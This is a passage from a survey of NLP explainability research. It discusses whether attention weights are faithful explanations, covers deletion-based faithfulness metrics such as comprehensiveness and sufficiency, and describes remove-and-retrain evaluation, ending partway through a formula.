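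Wiegreffe and Pinter added controls that the original experiments lacked. In one, they trained the classifiers with every attention weight fixed at the same value. On AG News, a set of news articles, this gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. On IMDb the scores were 0.879 and 0.902, and on the diabetes task 0.706 and 0.775. If a model does equally well without learned attention, we can't learn much from changing its attention weights, so they dropped the news article and newsgroup datasets.

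In another control, they trained eight models that differed only in their random seed. On SST, the attention weights were very similar across models. For discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely with the seed alone, which makes the extreme alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then looked for alternatives that a whole model could produce. They trained a second BiLSTM, with its own attention layer, to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its weights as different as possible. For each text, the training minimised

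$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where $a$ is the adversarial model and $b$ the original. The first term is the difference between the predictions, the second is a measure of the difference between the weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second one counts. Such models do exist. On IMDb, one with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.405 from the original scored 0.906, slightly above the original's 0.902. On SST, one reached a divergence of 0.514 and scored 0.823 against 0.831. For the same change in output, however, the divergence was generally smaller than in the text-by-text search, which had exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate. Wiegreffe and Pinter said that the result should give pause to anyone looking to attention for the one true explanation.

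### Must a faithful explanation be unique?

Jacovi and Goldberg trace the disagreement to different assumptions. Jain and Wallace relied on the prediction assumption, that an explanation should stay the same if the input is the same and the output nearly so. Wiegreffe and Pinter relied more on the model assumption, and paired a model with an adversarial one that had matching predictions but different heat maps. But both experiments changed the step that the heat map describes. The altered network and the adversarial model average their hidden states differently from the originals, so a faithful account of that step has to differ too. Neither experiment therefore proves that the weights are an inaccurate account of it.

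The experiments show that the prediction often doesn't depend on the particular attention weights. If a heat map is read as showing that the review came out negative because the model put its weight on "waste", an equally negative output with the weight on "was" refutes that reading. The same result is compatible with the weaker claim that the final layer drew mainly on the hidden state at "waste". Similarly, the classifier that accepts either "superb" or "moving" needs only one of them, so neither word is necessary.

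Jain and Wallace acknowledged that a prediction may have several good explanations, but wanted the model to highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that whether an explanation must be unique depends on how explanation is defined. They did not require uniqueness if an explanation only has to be plausible, but accepted it as a well-defined requirement for anyone who wants to understand how the whole model gets from inputs to outputs. Someone who looks at a heat map to find out why a model classified a review as negative usually wants to know what the prediction depended on, and for that purpose the alternative weights are a serious problem.

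Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test avoids uniqueness. They took a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours, forced it to use a given set of attention weights, and trained the rest of it on the task. If the weights are arbitrary, they should be no help to this network. The table shows its F1 scores:

| Weights used by the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
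| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on every dataset, more than the weights it had learned itself. Adversarial weights greatly reduced performance except on the anemia task, where they did as well as the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute this tie to a few informative words in the anemia records, which an adversary can hardly avoid. The adversarial weights were also closer to the original weights on this task than on the other datasets.

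The weights of a normally trained BiLSTM are not arbitrary, since they tend to pick out words that are informative on their own, but this is different from being faithful. On IMDb, the adversarial BiLSTM that supplied the weights scored 0.905, as good as the original. Its weights were useless to the simple network because they fell on hidden states that contained information from other words, which the simple network lacks. They may still have accurately shown which hidden states the adversarial model relied on. Conversely, weights on informative words would help the simple network even if the BiLSTM's own prediction hardly depended on them.

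### Deleting attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights rank the hidden states correctly, whatever words those states represent. To delete a hidden state, they set its weight to zero and scaled up the others so that the weights again summed to one. Without the rescaling, the weighted average would have shrunk in a way that never occurred in training. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and predicted the star ratings of reviews, with five or ten possible answers.

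Deleting the state with the highest weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than deleting a random one. But in the models that weigh whole sentences, usually ten or fewer per text, neither deletion changed the predicted label in 84 to 90% of cases. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often carry the same evidence, so the model can lose any one of them without changing its prediction, a problem that leave-one-out also has.

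Serrano and Smith deleted states in order of attention weight until the label changed, and compared the number of deletions needed with other orders. Attention order usually needed fewer deletions than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight needed considerably fewer still. In every model whose encoder mixes information between words or sentences, the number of texts where the gradient order changed the label sooner was at least 1.6 times the number where the attention order did. If a smaller set of deletions is enough to change the label, the attention ranking has not found the states that mattered most, even if the gradient ranking is also incorrect. This inference treats a change of label as the sign of importance, which Serrano and Smith list as a limitation.

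The encoder made a large difference here too. In models that weigh individual words, far fewer deletions were needed to change the label when the encoder used only a word's close neighbours than when it was a recurrent network processing the whole text. Without any encoder, attention did as well as gradients or better. Bibal and colleagues describe two attempts to fix this problem in the BiLSTM. One group of researchers trained it to keep its hidden states distinct from each other, and another trained it to keep each state close to the word it represents. Both groups reported more faithful attention. Because both methods change the model's training to improve the explanation, the result is no longer an ordinary classifier explained afterwards.

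An attention weight can also be accurate and still mislead. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, point out that attention often falls on commas, full stops and the markers that separate sentences. The pattern of weights can itself carry information. Suppose every text contains the same two meaningless tokens, A and B. The attention layer can learn to favour A when the text looks positive and B when it looks negative, and the final layer can then predict the sentiment from whichever token is favoured. For a positive text, the heat map correctly highlights A, but the prediction depends on the words that led the attention layer to favour it.

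### Why use attention at all?

Bastings and Filippova argued that the dispute had overlooked attribution methods such as Integrated Gradients, which are designed to show which input words mattered most for a prediction. The participants wanted to know this too, and the explanation was usually for a developer who needed it to be faithful. Attribution methods follow the computation from the word embeddings to the output, whereas attention weights describe one step on the way, after the hidden states have already mixed the words together. They suggested using gradients directly, since critics had already judged attention by comparing it with gradients, and computing them takes only one line of code and one backward pass.

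Bibal and colleagues answer that the model has learned the weights anyway, so it would be convenient if they could also serve as explanations. They add that the dispute has prompted useful work on improving them. These are reasons to study attention more than to trust it today. Bastings and Filippova's argument is also limited, because it shows that attribution methods address the right question without showing that their scores are correct. They endorse no particular method and doubt that a list of scores per word could ever fully explain a deep network's prediction. They also allow that attention might suit a user with a different goal.

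Part of the dispute may come from differences between tasks. Attention weights matter more to the output when the model has to relate two texts. In research that both papers discuss, altering the weights did little harm when the input was a single text, as in sentiment classification, but greatly reduced performance in translation. Even in translation, attribution methods were better than attention at identifying which words correspond to each other. Other researchers have shown that a model can be trained to give little attention to words it still relies on, so a developer could hide that reliance from anyone inspecting a heat map of the weights.

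### Many layers and heads

GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 sets of attention weights. The 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 has 672. From the second layer on, every position contains information from other positions, so the BiLSTM's problem recurs at each of these layers. Each layer also adds its result to the previous hidden state, so information can move up through the network without passing through attention again.

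Weights can even change without any effect on a head's output. A head multiplies its weights by a matrix $V$, whose rows are the vectors being averaged. If the text has more tokens than these vectors have entries, there are always nonzero changes $\beta$ to the weights for which

$$\beta V = 0, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad (\alpha + \beta)V = \alpha V.$$

Some researchers therefore isolate the part of the attention weights that affects the output. Bibal and colleagues call this part effective attention and consider it a promising basis for faithful explanations.

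Another approach, attention flow, combines attention weights across layers. It treats the network as a system of pipes whose capacities are the attention weights, and calculates how much can flow from each input token to the top layer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that the resulting scores correlate better than raw weights with importance scores obtained from gradients and from deleting tokens. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that scores combining attention with gradients generally perform better than either alone.

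Attention heads can also be informative about the model in general. Researchers found heads in BERT that link verbs to their objects or nouns to their determiners. These findings describe what a head tends to do across many texts, which is different from explaining one prediction.

Recent experiments still find gaps between attention and influence. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) examines a transformer trained on a number-theory task that takes a numbered sequence of coefficients as input. To measure influence, the researchers replaced the model's internal values at one position at a time. Position 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention. Position 11 was one of the two positions that received the most attention, but it wasn't among the ten most influential. The attention weights correctly showed that prime-numbered positions matter, but not which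 of them do.

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the raw attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every layer and head of four language models with up to 3 billion parameters. Attention to these tokens rose by 16 to 24%, but the hoped-for improvement in retaining context over a distance didn't appear. Two models showed no significant change. A third improved at short distances and got worse at longer ones, and the largest seemed to get worse, though on only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes a model's processing more than it controls it.

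That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment. They confirmed the rise in attention only for tokens five positions away, and pushing every head in the same direction is a crude intervention. More attention may also fail to help even where the existing attention was necessary. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied individual heads and specific relations between words. They found that some heads improve translation when they attend to the right words, but a head's average attention to a relation doesn't necessarily relate to performance. Maka and colleagues think several heads have learned the same function.

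People still look at attention maps. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) describes them as a widely used debugging tool, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to treat them as a "hypothesis generator" and use other methods to establish causes. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces how researchers have moved from looking at the maps to disabling attention heads and observing the effects.

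Attention weights can also be used to compute attribution scores. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduces AT2, which learns from examples how much each head's weights should count when predicting the effect of removing part of the input. Its scores are about as good as those of methods that need far more computation. AT2 checks attention weights against the effects of removal instead of assuming that a high weight means an important word, so any flaw in removal as a measure of importance carries over to its scores.

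## Scoring explanations by deleting words

Researchers most often check a heat map by deleting its highest- or lowest-scoring words and seeing how the output changes. This works only if the model responds sensibly to text with missing words. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) found that models often don't respond sensibly to such text.

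### Input reduction

Their procedure, input reduction, deletes the words that seem to matter least:

1. Score each word by how much the model's confidence in its answer falls without it.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shortened text. If the answer is still the same, return to step 1.
4. If the answer has changed, put the last word back and stop.

The remaining words should be the important ones. Feng and colleagues used gradient times input as a shortcut for leave-one-out, and it picked the same words. At each step, they also tried removing different words from among the five lowest-scoring ones and followed several versions in parallel, to find the shortest text that still produced the same answer.

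The experiments used recurrent networks on three tasks. One model answered questions about a passage (the SQuAD dataset), another answered questions about a picture (VQA), and a third judged whether a second sentence follows from a first (SNLI). Words were deleted only from the question or, in SNLI, from the second sentence.

In one SQuAD passage, John Jacob Astor invests $100,000 in a lighting system, but Tesla spends the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. Input reduction cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" down to the single word "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

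This was typical. The shortened texts averaged about two words, while the model's confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. Feng and colleagues then gave people 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. The model was therefore right on every shortened version too, but people mostly were not:

| Task | Words left | Words left after the remedy | People's accuracy, full text | Shortened text | Shortened text after the remedy |
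|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 4.97 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 |
| SNLI, second sentence follows | 1.50 | 2.20 | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 |
| SNLI, neither | 1.50 | 2.20 | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 |
| SNLI, sentences conflict | 1.50 | 2.20 | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 |
| VQA | 2.30 | 2.87 | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 |

(The SNLI lengths are averages over all three answers, and the SQuAD accuracies are F1 scores.) When people had to choose between a text shortened this way and one shortened at random to the same length, they preferred each about half the time.

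Feng and colleagues blame two properties of the models, the first of which is overconfidence. Training rewards a model for putting high probability on the correct answer to a real question, but doesn't teach it to be unsure when a question makes no sense. In one example, the question was "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", and the passage also said where the Panthers practised. The first word removed was "Broncos". The question no longer specified a team, but the model's confidence stayed around 0.9, even when only "Where did practice Super?" remained. Leave-one-out correctly gave "Broncos" a low score in this case, because the model made little use of the word.

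The other property is that heat maps can change a great deal when an unimportant word is deleted, even if the prediction stays nearly the same. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third. Input reduction recomputes the heat map before each deletion, so it can delete a word that was ranked most important one step earlier. This explains how leave-one-out can highlight sensible words in a full question while input reduction, which uses the same kind of score, ends with nonsense.

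As a remedy, they trained the models further, on ordinary examples and on the shortened texts $\tilde{x}$ together, to maximise

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\bigl(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\bigr).$$

Here $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the correct answer $y$, $\lambda$ is a constant, and $H$ is the entropy, which is largest when the model spreads its probability evenly over the answers. The remedy hardly affected accuracy on ordinary examples. The Tesla question now shrank only to "spend Astor money on ?", with a confidence of 0.52. Training on randomly shortened texts did not have this benefit.

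When Feng and colleagues gave the shortened SNLI sentences to a model with a different design, it made the same prediction 81.3% of the time. SNLI is known to contain accidental patterns that let a model guess the answer from the second sentence alone, so some of these short remnants may be cues that both models had learned rather than glitches. A confident answer to "did" or "dancing" could mean that the model relies on that word or that it gives confident answers to almost anything, and the confidence alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

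### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard deletion scores come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. Let $r$ be the words that an explanation highlights in a text $x$, and $f$ the model's confidence in the label it predicted for the full text. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(r).$$

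Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are deleted, so higher scores are better. Sufficiency is the drop when only the highlighted words are kept, so lower scores are better, despite the name.

Suppose a classifier gives "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" a 0.90 probability of being negative (all probabilities here are invented). The probability is 0.35 without "hate" and 0.80 for "hate" alone. A heat map that highlights "hate" therefore has a comprehensiveness of 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 and a sufficiency of 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10, both good. Now suppose the map highlights "interesting" instead. The probability is 0.96 without that word and 0.05 for that word alone, so comprehensiveness is −0.06 and sufficiency is 0.85, both bad. Comprehensiveness is negative because the classifier became more confident when the highlighted word was deleted.

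A heat map usually gives every word a score rather than selecting certain words, so DeYoung and colleagues compute both measures for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens and average the results. They also score random heat maps for comparison. On FEVER, where the model checks claims against a source text, attention weights scored almost the same as random ones, with a comprehensiveness of 0.037 against 0.034 and a sufficiency of 0.122 for both. LIME did much better, with a comprehensiveness of 0.212 and a sufficiency of 0.014, and it had the best comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets.

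Input reduction shows how these scores can mislead. If we count only the question as the input, the word "did" has a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13 for the Tesla question. Lower is better, so "did" scores better than the full question, whose sufficiency is zero by definition.

DeYoung and colleagues called how to measure faithfulness an open question and did not claim that their scores were the best possible, but the scores became standard and are still used. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) applies them to LIME and SHAP explanations of large language models with attention layers removed. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) uses them as a sanity check on models that should have had no real signal to learn.

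### Each method does best on its own test

LIME may do well on ERASER for a reason that has little to do with faithfulness. LIME fits its formula to the model's outputs on texts with words missing, and ERASER scores it on the same kind of text.

Ju and colleagues tested how much such a match between method and test matters. They trained BERT to classify the film-review sentences of SST-2, with 86.4% accuracy, and compared three attribution methods that remove words in different ways:

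- Leave-one-out deletes the word.
- Marg replaces it with the words that BERT considers likely in that position, and averages the model's outputs according to how likely each replacement is.
- HEDGE splits the sentence into smaller and smaller phrases at the points where the parts interact least. It scores a phrase by replacing everything else with padding, a meaningless filler token, and measuring how firmly the model still predicts the label.

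The paper that introduced Marg tested it by replacing words, while the HEDGE paper used deletion. Ju and colleagues ran both tests on all three methods, modifying 20% of the words. They measured either the average drop in the model's confidence or the area under the curve of confidence plotted against the number of words changed. They also added their own test, which replaces the low-ranked words with padding.

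| Test | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete top words: fall in confidence (higher is better) | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Delete top words: area (lower is better) | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Replace top words: fall in confidence (higher is better) | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Replace top words: area (lower is better) | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| Pad low-ranked words: averaged score (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
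| Pad low-ranked words: area (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

Leave-one-out scores best when the test deletes words, Marg when it replaces them, and HEDGE when it pads them. The best method is the same under both ways of measuring the effect. HEDGE ranks last in all four original tests but first in both tests designed to suit it.

A deletion score is itself an attribution method. If an explanation highlights a single word, its comprehensiveness is exactly that word's leave-one-out score, and if it highlights several, a leave-one-out score for the group. A researcher who grades Marg by deleting words is therefore measuring how closely Marg agrees with a form of leave-one-out. That would test faithfulness only if we already knew that deletion, rather than replacement or padding, gives the right answer. Ju and colleagues conclude that nobody should use these tests to rank attribution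 methods.

Their experiment is small, and Marg's lead over leave-one-out on the replacement test is only 0.013. But Liu, Meng and colleagues had found the same pattern in *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?* (2020), with other methods, on three datasets and three kinds of model. Plain gradients and their variants did best when the test moved word embeddings a short distance. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients tended to do best when the test zeroed the embeddings, and attention weights tended to do best when it blocked attention.

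Liu and colleagues still found the scores useful for showing which of several methods meant to measure the same thing does so more accurately. When the test deleted words by setting their embeddings to zero, Integrated Gradients beat gradient times input, as expected, since it follows the whole path to zero instead of extrapolating from the start. Integrated Gradients also improved as they added more steps along the path. When two methods are meant to measure different things, however, which one scores better depends largely on the choice of test.

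In *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, Zhou and Shah (2022) suggest that if a high deletion score makes an explanation good, we could search directly for the explanation with the highest score. They prove that leave-one-out is already optimal for two tests, so these need no search. One test is whether deleting the top word changes the label, and the other is whether the scores rank the words by the effect of deleting each one alone. The proofs are short because leave-one-out scores are defined as those effects.

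For comprehensiveness and sufficiency they had to search. A sentence in their film-review data has 19 words on average, which can be ranked in about $10^{17}$ ways. Their program builds a ranking from the top down, trying each word in the next place and keeping the 100 best partial rankings. This is how the results compare for a RoBERTa classifier:

| Method | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
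|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.740 | 0.020 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |

No method can beat leave-one-out when words are deleted one at a time, but it does poorly when several are deleted together. This is at least partly because some words are redundant, like "superb" and "moving" in the earlier example.

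Such a search might find explanations that exploit quirks of the model. Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence of this, and the explanations also did well on other deletion tests and on tests with a known answer. They see definitions of a good explanation and tests of one as interchangeable. On this view, "the words whose removal lowers the model's confidence most" is a legitimate kind of explanation. But that supports Ju and colleagues' point about rankings. If the score defines the goal, LIME's 0.682 measures how close LIME comes to that goal, and we still need another reason to think that the goal is faithfulness.

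### Texts unlike anything in training

Deleting "hate" from "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting" leaves "I the movie though the plot is interesting", which is unlike anything the model was trained on. The model's response to this out-of-distribution input may be poor evidence of how it processes normal reviews. If its confidence falls, the cause could be the loss of "hate" or the oddity of the text.

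Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) describe the harm more precisely in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. People expect a heat map to show what the model has learned to treat as evidence. If the test texts resemble nothing in the training data, the model has learned nothing about them, and its response depends largely on accidents such as its random starting weights. Hase and colleagues use Jacovi and Goldberg's term "socially misaligned" for such explanations, meaning that they convey a different kind of information from what people think they convey.

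They illustrate this with a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. To explain a classification, one replaces the word with a special blank token. Since the word was the whole input, only the blank remains, and the score is always

$$f(\text{word}) - f(\text{blank}).$$

The dictionary has no entry for the blank, so the training examples don't constrain $f(\text{blank})$. Two copies of the model, trained from different random seeds, might both give "awful" a 0.95 probability of being negative, while the first gives the blank 0.50 and the second gives it 0.90 (these numbers are invented too). The importance of "awful" would then be 0.45 in the first copy and 0.05 in the second, even if the copies agree on every word in the dictionary.

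Some ways of removing a word may lower a model's accuracy less than others. Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets, removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random, and measured how far accuracy fell. They removed tokens in five ways: cutting them out, replacing them with the blank token, setting their embeddings to zero, stopping the model from attending to them, and averaging over likely replacements. Accuracy fell least when they used blanks or stopped attention. Cutting tokens out, the usual practice, was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than the better of these two methods for RoBERTa on film reviews. Setting embeddings to zero was up to 10.5 points worse for BERT.

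Averaging over likely replacements was often more than 10 points worse than the best method, even though it gives the model the most natural text. Accuracy may be a poor measure of how strange the text is here, because a natural replacement can make the original label wrong, as when "wonderful" replaces "awful".

There is also evidence that strange inputs distort the scores themselves. In another experiment, Hase and colleagues tried random highlights, up to a fixed number of model runs, and kept the one with the best score. This search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. On SNLI it found highlights with an average sufficiency of −1.5 points, so the model was slightly more confident with most of the text missing than with all of it. For copies of the model also trained on texts with missing tokens, the best sufficiency the same search found was 15.4 points.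 On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, the extra training lowered comprehensiveness from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues infer that ordinary models make good scores easier to get because more fragments can push their confidence to 0 or 1. But the extra training also produces a different model, so some of the change could reflect what that model relies on.

### Raising the scores without changing the explanations

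If a model can treat texts with deleted words differently from ordinary ones, someone could exploit this. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) did so in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* to show how little the ERASER scores guarantee. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people optimise for it.

They put a wrapper around an existing classifier. The wrapper's main part is a second BERT model, trained to recognise whether an input is an ordinary text, only the highlighted words of a text, or a text with those words missing. For the last two, it also learns to recognise the label that the classifier had predicted. The wrapper passes ordinary inputs to the original classifier and returns the result unchanged. It reports a confidence of 1 in the recognised label if the input contains only the highlighted words, and 0 if those words are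 missing.

In their example, a classifier is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is positive. Without the highlighted words, its confidence is 40%, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. The wrapper outputs 0% instead of 40%, which raises comprehensiveness to 0.7, the maximum for that prediction.

On ERASER's film reviews, with the top 10% of tokens highlighted, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention weights, from 0.26 to 0.83 for Integrated Gradients, and from 0.38 to 0.82 for LIME. The average gain, including random highlights, was 0.59. Sufficiency improved by only 0.05 on average, partly because it had less room to improve: the classifier was already 85.8% confident when given only the highlighted words. On BoolQ, the average gains were 0.63 for comprehensiveness and 0.20 for sufficiency. The classifiers' F1 scores stayed the same on both datasets.

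There is a ceiling on what anyone can achieve on the two scores together. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives

$$\bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus r)\bigr] - \bigl[f(x) - f(r)\bigr] = f(r) - f(x \setminus r) \le 1.$$

For LIME on BoolQ, the wrapper raised this difference from 0.16 to 1.00. On film reviews, even random highlights, which contain no information about the classifier, reached a comprehensiveness of 0.65 with the wrapper, compared with 0.38 for LIME without it.

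The wrapped classifier is a different model from the unwrapped one, and its scores describe it correctly, since it does lose all confidence when the highlighted words are deleted. But the scores don't help anyone who wants to know how the model judges ordinary reviews, because the wrapped and unwrapped models behave alike on those. Two models can agree on every text that people actually write and still have completely different deletion scores. The experiment shows that a company could raise its scores without improving any explanation. It is not evidence that published scores are off by this much, because it doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything like the wrapper.

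### Comparing the metrics

Deletion tests also contradict each other. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, scored four explanations of why a model classified "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" as positive. Sufficiency ranked leave-one-out first and LIME last, but LIME came first and leave-one-out last on a metric that counts how many of the top words must be deleted to change the label.

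To decide which metrics to trust, Chan and colleagues defined diagnosticity, the probability that a metric $F$ prefers the more faithful of two explanations:

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v).$$

Here $u \succ v$ means that $u$ is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ means that the metric $F$ ranks $u$ higher. The same definition works for metrics that grade written explanations. Estimating $D(F)$ requires pairs in which we already know which explanation is more faithful, and if we could tell that in general, we wouldn't need the metric. Chan and colleagues instead use pairs in which one explanation is very probably more faithful. They prove that if the probability of misordering a pair is below $\varepsilon$, the estimate differs from the true diagnosticity by less than $\varepsilon$, apart from sampling error.

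They generated the more faithful explanation in each pair with LIME, leave-one-out, plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, and the less faithful one by giving every token a random score. They tested six metrics on 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, BERT and a convolutional network (CNN), an older design that processes a few neighbouring words at a time.

| Metric | What it measures | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, CNN | Model runs per text |
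|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Confidence lost without the top tokens | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | Confidence lost with only the top tokens | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | Whether confidence rises in step with the scores as tokens return, least important first | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Fraction of tokens | Share of top tokens to delete before the label changes | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
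| Correlation | Match between each token's score and the effect of deleting it alone | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Most informative token | Whether deleting the top token changes the label | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

Random guessing would score 50%. The last metric scores far below that because it usually produces a tie, since deleting one word seldom changes the label, whichever word it is. Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest diagnosticity and need few runs.

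The recommendation is based on an easy test, because the "unfaithful" explanations in the experiment are random. People need metrics to choose between methods such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, or to catch an explanation that looks sensible but is wrong, and the experiment tests neither. LIME and leave-one-out also compute their scores by removing words, so deletion metrics should easily distinguish them from random explanations, for the reason Ju and colleagues gave.

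Even on this easy test, comprehensiveness did not score the real explanation higher in almost a quarter of the pairs. The metric may have been wrong in those cases, or the real explanation may have been so poor that random scores happened to be more faithful, which would mean that $\varepsilon$ isn't small. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Measuring diagnosticity properly requires explanations whose faithfulness is known independently, and Chan and colleagues suggest getting them from simple models that people can read directly, such as linear regression.

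### When a deletion is meaningful

The best defence of deletion tests is that they measure a real causal effect. Hase and colleagues concede this, although they go on to argue against out-of-distribution inputs. For a single trained model, there is "no ambiguity about what causes a drop in model confidence", because the prediction changed when someone replaced part of the input. Neither a heat map of attention weights nor the words a human annotator would have chosen are guaranteed to show what affected the prediction.

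Deleting a word shows how the model's output changes when one particular text replaces another. Readers want to know what the model would have done without the information in that word, and deletion shows this only if the model treats the gap as missing information. This assumption is sometimes reasonable. Removing one sentence from a long article usually leaves a normal article, and deleting "mostly" from "an intermittently pleasing but mostly routine effort" leaves an ordinary phrase of a kind the model may well have seen. Deleting "routine" instead leaves "an intermittently pleasing but mostly effort", which is ungrammatical.

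By the same reasoning, sufficiency is often the riskier of the two scores, because it discards most of the text. Sun computes both scores for current language models and, for long texts, uses only the top 1 to 5% of tokens, partly to avoid inputs that are too sparse. At these settings, comprehensiveness removes at most 5% of the text, but sufficiency still removes at least 95%.

Sometimes the damaged texts themselves matter. If people try to get abusive messages past a filter by leaving words out, the filter's developer needs to know how it responds to messages with missing words, however strange they look. Deletion can also expose a fault in the model, as it did with "Broncos". For these purposes, we can use the score without assuming anything more about the model's reasoning.

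Developers can also make deletion meaningful through training, either by retraining the model on texts with the words already removed or by including gaps in its training from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, training an 8-billion-parameter model on masked text so that it learned to treat masked positions as containing no information.

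## Training a model so that deletion is a fair test

Retraining is the older of these two ways to make deletion a fair test. The newer way is to put random gaps into the training texts, which lets researchers test the finished model itself.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the retraining test for image classifiers. They call it ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

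1. Train a classifier and compute a heat map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels (say, half of them) with an average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare this with the accuracy when random pixels are replaced instead.

The new classifier was trained on images with blanked-out pixels, so their unfamiliarity can't explain a fall in accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does when random pixels are blanked out, the heat map highlights pixels that carry information about the label.

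Retraining makes a large difference. Hooker and colleagues used a classifier that got 76.68% of photographs right on ImageNet, a standard collection. When they replaced 90% of the pixels at random, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a classifier retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the drop therefore came from the unfamiliar input, not from lost information. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, two ways of making heat maps, seemed to work without retraining, but with retraining they did worse than random pixels on all three datasets. Two methods that combine heat maps from 15 noisy copies of each image did far better than random.

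### Redundant words

When accuracy doesn't fall, either the removed parts didn't matter or other parts carry the same information. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." A faithful heat map may highlight only "great". If we mask that word and retrain, the new model can still learn the sentiment from "liked", so accuracy stays high and the heat map looks unfaithful.

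Their solution, Recursive ROAR, recomputes the heat maps after each round of masking. They mask the top 10% of tokens in every text, train a new model, and use its heat maps to choose the next 10%, until every token is masked. The new model can't use "great", so a faithful method should now highlight "liked", which the next round masks. They checked this on artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same information about the label. With a linear model's weights as the explanation, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal removal order and ordinary ROAR didn't.

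To get a single score, let $b(r)$ be the accuracy after masking a share $r$ of the tokens at random, and $p(r)$ the accuracy after masking the same share by heat map. The score is

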